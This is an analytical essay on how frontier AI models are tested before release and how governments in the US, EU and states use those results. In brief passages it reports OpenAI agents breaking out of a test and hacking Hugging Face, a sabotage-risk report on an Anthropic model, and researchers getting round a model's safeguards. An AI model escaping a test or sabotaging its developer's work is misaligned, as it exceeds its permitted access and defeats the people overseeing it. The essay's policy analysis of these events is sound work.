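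All this has to arrive before the launch, and good testing takes time. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. The company found that this schedule pushed its teams to repeat tests when they could have improved them. It once finished testing three days late to improve elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months, which allows better tests but requires a larger safety margin because models improve more between assessments.

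### When a test can no longer rule anything out

A test saturates when nearly every new model gets a high score, whether or not it is dangerous. The developer's test in the earlier example flagged 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and had a value of 5.4. Suppose models improve until the test flags 99% of dangerous ones and 95% of safe ones. A positive result then raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 20.7%. Negative results are still informative, but they are so rare that the test's value falls to about 0.2.

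The developer can commission a harder test, such as an uplift study, if there is time. Otherwise it can treat the model as dangerous, or fall back on expert judgement.

Anthropic's policy in February 2026 had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company determined, partly by judgement, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Because of these doubts, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

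This was candid, and a report on sabotage addresses the danger more directly than another coding benchmark would. But subjective judgement is most vulnerable to launch pressure. If a model scores 40% on a test with a limit of 50%, there is little to argue about, but a panel of employees who "lean towards no" may be influenced partly by the release date.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

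Nine months earlier, Anthropic had been more cautious with Claude Opus 4. It released the model on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security against theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explained that the company had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but could no longer rule out the danger as it had for every earlier model.

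Part of the evidence was a small uplift study in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with ordinary internet access averaged 25% and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with a margin of about 13 percentage points. The result made "probably safe" a poor basis for releasing the model without protection. It did not prove that the model was dangerous, because people who can plan a weapon on paper may still be unable to make one.

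Anthropic could act on such ambiguous evidence because the protections were ready. It had published its plans for them in October 2024, seven months before the launch. If the only alternative had been an open-ended delay, Anthropic would have needed a much higher probability of danger to justify acting, and the same study might well not have affected its decision.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, the company also stopped requiring Level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main biological threat came from many people getting round the filters, and that a stolen copy of the model would add little to that threat. This is a fair argument about the threat, but the timing shows how a developer can meet a standard partly by revising it.

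The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was far less ambiguous. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shared the model, it reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one of the company's tests, the earlier Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

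No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to restrict the release of Mythos. Earlier versions had listed hacking as an ability to keep under assessment, but version 3.0 removed it about six weeks before the announcement, so the restriction was management's choice. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later cited the restriction as a sacrifice for safety and said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. He may be right about the sacrifice, but outsiders have only his account of what the company would otherwise have done.

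I think written thresholds can still be useful. A threshold led the company to prepare a response for Opus 4 before it had a clear result. The company acted without a threshold for Mythos Preview because the result was so striking. Thresholds are most useful for intermediate results, where an executive could plausibly decide either way.

### Findings that changed little

Anthropic made a difficult measurement less important by changing the rule that depended on it. Two weeks after admitting how hard it was to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, the company removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. The new policy has a single, much higher threshold for automated research. It recommends that the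 industry make a similar argument about those risks but doesn't commit Anthropic to making one.

The higher threshold soon became a problem too. METR, an independent organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, examined Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, so it could still influence decisions about later models but not the decision about these.

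Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

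The announcement is some evidence for Anthropic's claim that it would be more candid once a positive result became less burdensome, but the announcement's formal consequences were modest. The rule on external review applies to models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model had. Anthropic also promises in the policy to delay development if it is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so that condition may never be met.

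Anthropic did slow down later that month, but on its own initiative. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The test that changed this release was of safeguards rather than capabilities. This makes sense for a developer that already assumes its next model will be dangerous, because it still needs to know whether its safeguards work.

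A voluntary delay is hard for outsiders to assess. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had given METR and other evaluators access to its models similar to what employees have. Those evaluators may be able to answer such questions if they can also see the training schedule.

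### Limits agreed between developers

Anthropic's case against pausing alone would be much weaker if its competitors agreed to the same limits. On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026).

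The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words or word fragments $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the formula is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. If the model always gave that fragment a probability of 1/10, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

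This measure has some of the qualities that a release decision needs. Developers already track it in training, it takes little time to compute, and they could agree on a threshold before building the model. It also improves gradually, so it would not saturate as abruptly as an exam that models suddenly begin to pass.

Perplexity is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that fairly small language models already predicted the next word better than people did, yet none of those models threatened human control of the world. A limit on perplexity would rely on a link between prediction and dangerous abilities, and that link may differ from one developer's models to another's.

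Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Such training can make a model much better at tasks such as breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

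Kaplan's last objection seems to me the most serious, because it applies even if everyone reports honestly. Gaming is partly a practical problem. Models divide text into fragments differently, so developers would need to measure prediction per character to compare their figures. An outsider would also need to keep a test text secret and check which version of the model had been measured.

Developers might still use perplexity to decide when to run fuller tests, and base the actual limits on dangerous abilities. They would then also need to run those tests on any model that had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning, or the models that Kaplan worries about would not get the fuller tests.

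## Testing for security agencies before release

A security agency usually can't stop a model's release, but it can prepare for it. If it learns early that a new model is good at hacking, it can repair government systems, warn hospital and power grid operators, and help choose which defenders get the model first. In June 2026 the US government designed a testing arrangement around these powers, but it has since published very little about how the arrangement works or what the tests have found.

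### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The Treasury shares the job with the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks.

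The departments also need a threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no figure or further definition and leaves the determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult CISA, the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity) and others. Developers and researchers can see assessments only "as appropriate".

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under the order, the 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be weeks before public release, though news reports have often described the period as ending at release. An earlier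 draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

These steps are all voluntary, and section 3 of the order, which contains them, rules out its use as authority for a compulsory licence or permit. An agency that gets an alarming result on day 30 therefore has no power under this section to make the developer delay the release.

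### Why the agencies test hacking

The agencies that run the benchmark can act on its cybersecurity results themselves. Under the order, CISA issues binding directives to civilian agencies and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and decide which patches should go out first.

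These powers explain the choice of domain fairly well. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a common type of server, CISA can order every civilian agency to fix its servers, whereas nobody can immunize the population against a new pathogen in 30 days.

The agencies' powers also help to explain the secrecy. Attackers can use news of a hole in hospital software until the hospitals fix it, while the agencies can give their orders and warnings in private. The agencies therefore lose much less from secrecy than legislators, who can't pass a law because of a result that nobody may discuss, or insurers, who can't use such a result to set prices.

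The "covered" label is only a screen, since it doesn't tell CISA what to repair. For that, testers have to use the access period to record which kinds of software the model breaks into, how much human help it needs and what an attack costs. They should test it without safeguards, as a thief would use it, and on copies of the systems that agencies and hospitals actually run. The screen should also err towards flagging models. A missed model costs the agencies their whole head start, whereas a false alarm costs the developer a month at most. (If the NSA flagged everything, though, developers might stop volunteering.)

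Time is the main constraint. Take the earlier example, in which a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and the probability that a model is dangerous is 0.2. Suppose emergency patching costs 5, spread evenly over the full 30 days, and each day of patching prevents 2% of the harm. The agency can choose between two tests. One takes 20 days, detects 90% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones. The other takes two days, detects 80% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones.

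| What the agency does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Waits for the 20-day test and patches if it is positive | 16.8 |
| Patches for 30 days without testing | 13 |
| Runs the two-day test and patches if it is positive | 12.5 |
| Starts patching at once and stops if the 20-day test is negative | 12.2 |

Waiting for the better test is worse than patching without any test, because two-thirds of the time for repairs has passed when the result arrives. The order's deadlines fit this reasoning, whether or not anyone planned it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists most of the defensive work as due on 2 July and the benchmark as due on 1 August.

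The figure of 2% a day may be generous. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collect comments from staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One points out that access to a powerful model alone won't make a hospital with a tiny security team much safer. Another worries that 30 days is too short, since outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the time developers gave them. A longer window would help with both problems, but it would also delay access for companies that could use the model to find their own flaws.

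### What the benchmark leaves out

The order's benchmark covers only hacking, and the finished framework seems to as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as measures of offensive cyber ability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered. Rosen and O’Brien's contributors want the designation to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as the ability to speed up AI research.

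The agencies' powers justify including hacking better than they justify leaving out biology. The government chose which agencies to involve and could have included its health and biosecurity officials. After a positive result, those officials could have quickly started pressing the developer for better filters or asking companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers more carefully. It is also odd that the order has no test for biological weapons, since concern about them reportedly contributed to the decision to stop publishing test results, as Gizmodo notes.

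CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, may be filling the gap through its own agreements with developers, which cover national security risks in general. But an agency that learned of a biological danger through CAISI would have no 30-day window and no clearinghouse to pass the finding to.

Models that stay inside the company are another gap. The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so they never start if the developer plans no release. Developers often use their best models internally long before anyone else does, and Rosen and O'Brien's collection includes a proposal to benchmark those models regardless of what the company plans to do with them. This matters even for cyber defence, because a thief could steal an unreleased model while the agencies were preparing for the weaker one on sale.

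Voluntary testing misses developers who don't take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a weakness of any voluntary scheme, along with narrow criteria and short reviews. The developers most worth testing may include some who decline because they expect a bad result.

### The licence that arrived anyway

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts. The order's language about licences restricts only section 3, and Commerce relied on export-control law, which the order did not change. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI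 power center* (2026) called the result effectively a licensing regime.

The US government's CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the evaluations had little influence on what happened. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce acted after a US company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Axios reports that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

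The finding that changed the government's behaviour was about safeguards, and it came from a company that knew whom to call. Testers in a small office several levels below a cabinet secretary can produce a better result and still have less influence on the government.

Two weeks later, Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reports that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

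A developer thinking of declining the voluntary tests now has to consider what happened to Anthropic. This gives the agencies much more influence than section 3 does. It also makes the tests riskier for developers, because they can't know which result would lead to another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that companies would at least know them in advance.

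### How CAISI stopped publishing

The dispute over secrecy began before the order. On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

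Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Neither Commerce nor the White House gave Rozen an explanation.

On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's account of the story. CAISI would continue testing models for the government. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did.

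Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the NSA had an important role, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that businesses use them to avoid insecure Chinese models.

Both evaluations that Budd cited tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service points out that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public reporting of results either. The halt may therefore have removed less public information about American models than it seems. Its larger effect may be on what CAISI could have published as its testing expanded.

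In July, CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, also resigned in July, after about three months in the job. His predecessor, Collin Burns, had held it for four days.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it didn't disclose the contents. Many people had expected to read the framework, because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went over the framework with officials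 the next day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August to ask why officials had removed the two directors, deleted the page about the agreements and blocked the reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also cited reporting that CAISI had dropped its findings on censorship and propaganda from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, and asked for answers by 1 September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

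The Kimi K3 assessment was about a Chinese model, but it came out before Khanna's letter and was a joint project with the British, so it would be an exaggeration to describe what followed as a return to publishing about Chinese models only. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will lead the centre to soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope it will bring more money and attention.

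On 24 November the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.) The draft gives guidance on method, which may improve other people's uplift studies, but it does not assess any model. No government assessment of an American model appears to have come out since the June instruction.

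### For and against secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that publication helps attackers. An earlier example put the harm from this at 20 units, on top of the 100 units from a dangerous, unprotected model. Publication is then worthwhile only if it leads people outside the government to prevent more than a sixth of the total harm (20 out of 120 units). A detailed description of how the model broke into a water company's network might fail that test. A short warning to update certain software this week would probably pass, since it helps attackers less and may persuade nearly as many water companies to act.

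Secrecy also keeps the questions out of developers' training data and lets the NSA base its tasks on what it knows about foreign hackers, knowledge it would never put in a public benchmark. A company may also be more willing to hand over a model that has no safeguards if it trusts that the results will stay private.

The questions and any working attacks should stay secret, at least until defenders have made the repairs. The case for keeping the threshold secret is less clear. According to Axios, the government treats it as classified too. This hides from other countries what the NSA finds alarming, and makes it harder for a developer to build a model that falls just short. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will need a month of government access, and outsiders can't object if the threshold is too high.

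The case for hiding the framework is much weaker. It is supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, security against insiders and the choice of partners, none of which would help anyone hack a hospital. In the remark to Axios, the official gave no security reason for withholding it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, judged from leaks that the framework missed many of the main safety concerns. The White House could answer such criticism by publishing the framework.

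Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a small one may discover late in development that its model is covered.

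Delayed publication would meet many of these objections. The government could release the framework now, and a summary of each assessment once the important patches were out. Security researchers already handle software flaws in much this way, telling the maker first and the public later. The delay would need a fixed limit, because officials could otherwise keep extending it by finding another system that still needs a patch.

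### Who checks the NSA director

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that another weakness is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the director makes a mistake in either role, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch it.

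The order's wording is less clear than that. It tells the three departments to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Rosen and O'Brien take this to mean that the departments set the threshold and the director decides which models exceed it. Their reading separates the two roles slightly more, but the objection still holds because the NSA helps set the standard that its director applies.

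The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Candidates include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with the agencies concerned. They don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria an organisation must meet to qualify as a trusted partner.

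Publishing the criteria seems an easy improvement. It would help a regional power company judge whether to apply, and make it harder to give early access as a political favour. The case for the outside assessors is more mixed. They would be independent of the developers, but the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, funds several of them, so they would be checking an important customer. They could still catch technical errors, which is most of their job under the proposal.

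If they reviewed every model, they would also use up some of the 30 days that agencies need for patching. They could avoid this by reviewing the benchmark and threshold in advance, then checking a sample of past decisions. Rosen and O'Brien's collection suggests giving qualified private evaluators access as well, partly because government staff may not be able to keep up with the number of new models.

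### Testing before the British or with them

The order gives US agencies up to 30 days with a model before any "other trusted partners" get access. UK AISI would have to wait if it counts as a partner, and the order makes no provision for it if it doesn't. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and the British government did not respond to its questions. The June letter to Anthropic was stricter, because its licence requirement for every foreign person would on its face have covered British government testers.

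The US has reasons to go first. Most of the leading developers are American, and each additional tester is another place a model or finding could leak from. The Congressional Research Service warns that even gathering this material in US federal systems creates a target for attackers.

But the British have so far had more to show for their testing. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, and none from CAISI. This is imperfect evidence, since CAISI may have reported problems that the developers could not mention in public. The difference in resources makes it plausible, though. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. (The Associated Press makes the budget gap about eightfold, apparently because it leaves out a loan that Transformer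 counts.)

If a developer delays British testing for a month to satisfy Washington but keeps the same launch date, it loses a month in which UK AISI might have found a flaw in its safeguards. The American agencies also lose, because two independent tests can justify a burdensome precaution that neither would justify alone. The British and American institutes have already agreed to share research and testing, and their work on Kimi K3 showed that they can assess a model together. Doing the same with an unreleased American model would require giving a foreign agency access during the first 30 days, which the order reserves for the US government.

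## Producing evidence a regulator can enforce

A regulator usually has to tell the company what it found, and the company can challenge the decision in court, whereas a security agency can act on a finding it never shows anyone. So a regulator needs a result that would persuade a judge, and a law that lets it act on that result.

### What a result has to prove

Depending on the law, a regulator may be able to demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, fine it, or restrict the model. More drastic steps need better evidence. A regulator mostly needs a reason to ask for documents, but to take a model off the market it has to show that this particular model poses a danger the law recognises. The developer's lawyers will ask which version the testers used, with what prompts and tools, what they assumed about real attackers, and whether anyone else got the same result. Many published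 results would be hard to defend against these questions because they leave out settings that another tester would need to repeat the test.

In the earlier worked example, the probability of danger is 0.2. Suppose the developer refuses to add protection, and the regulator can order it only by proving that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Without a test, the regulator cannot order protection and expects a loss of 20. A positive result from the developer's test raises the probability to 0.69, which is enough for an order. With the test, the expected loss falls to 4.6, so the test is worth 15.4 to the regulator.

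If courts would throw out the evidence 40% of the time because nobody could repeat the test, its value falls to about 9.2. A simpler test that detects 80% of dangerous models instead of 90%, with the same false alarm rate, would be worth about 12.2 if courts accepted its evidence 90% of the time. A regulator can therefore reasonably prefer a less accurate test that other people can repeat. The test also needs a low false alarm rate, because if it flagged more than a quarter of safe models, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous could not rise above one half, even if the test caught every dangerous model.

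Laws rarely state their standard of evidence as a probability. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Nobody can yet say what evaluation score would meet that standard.

### The EU's powers and the Model Report

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. It adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU market. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

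These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), order measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models.

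Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report has to contain:

- a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and the principles it is meant to follow
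- a detailed argument that the systemic risks are acceptable, including safety margins and the conditions under which the argument would fail
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- all relevant evaluation results, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- the safeguards, their limitations and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months
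- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any

The random samples are especially useful to a regulator, because someone who reads five attempts at a hacking task may notice that the model failed because a tool crashed, which a score of zero would not show. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Samwald and colleagues also require evaluations to be reproducible, free of methodological errors, and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. Testers have to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

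These requirements are mostly procedural. The Code comes close to requiring a result when it tells developers to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria must normally include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The AI Office can fairly easily show that a developer violated its own criteria, but to show that the criteria themselves are inadequate, it would have to rely on the much more general wording of the Act. It can do so because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

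The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has acted in good faith and sent an interim version. The report will therefore usually arrive too late to influence the launch, though it can support a later order to restrict or withdraw the model. The unit that would examine it has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They should see the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. An American developer may therefore have to leave out its most revealing hacking results if they come from the NSA's classified benchmark.

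### The first EU requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

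On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

The spokesman was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, two of which had broken out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Gao. It is also unclear whether the Act covers such a case, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu argues that this may exempt a model that escapes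 during internal testing.

The Code does cover development before release, and it requires developers to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But a voluntary code for complying with the Act probably cannot extend the Act's scope. A regulator that tried to punish a developer for a model's escape during testing might therefore lose on this point, however good its evidence about the model.

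### California and New York

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. (The law defines such a risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.) The developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous and describes them in the framework. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

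Under this law, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer ignored its own framework or made a materially false statement about the risk. A frightening test result alone is not a violation. Even a false statement is allowed if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. An independent test might prove that a public claim was wrong, but the attorney general would probably need internal documents to show that the developer should have known.

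This approach rewards vague frameworks, since a company that promises only to "consider" a result can hardly break its promise. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. This seems too generous, because the standard sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describes its aim as more transparency and acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

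The law did not cover the Hugging Face hack either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now calls its narrow scope a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. At the start of December 2026, the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

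The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Its duties are due to start on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the laws of California and Illinois as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

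| | What the law demands | Who receives the evidence | Strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A procedure, with a report to the regulator | The AI Office | Recall of the model, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| California | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Civil penalties |
| New York (from 2027) | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | The public and the state | Civil penalties |
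| UK | Nothing specific to advanced models | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | None |

The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order against such laws, and the Justice Department has a task force targeting them, including California's, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade the courts or Congress to override them. Congress could also replace the state laws with a national one modelled on SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) opposes this, partly because SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply.

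### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

Even a well-documented test can depend on unproven assumptions. Testers usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it is safe enough. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this conclusion assumes the testers thought of every relevant threat, a model that fails the substitute task can't do the real one either, and the elicitation was good enough.

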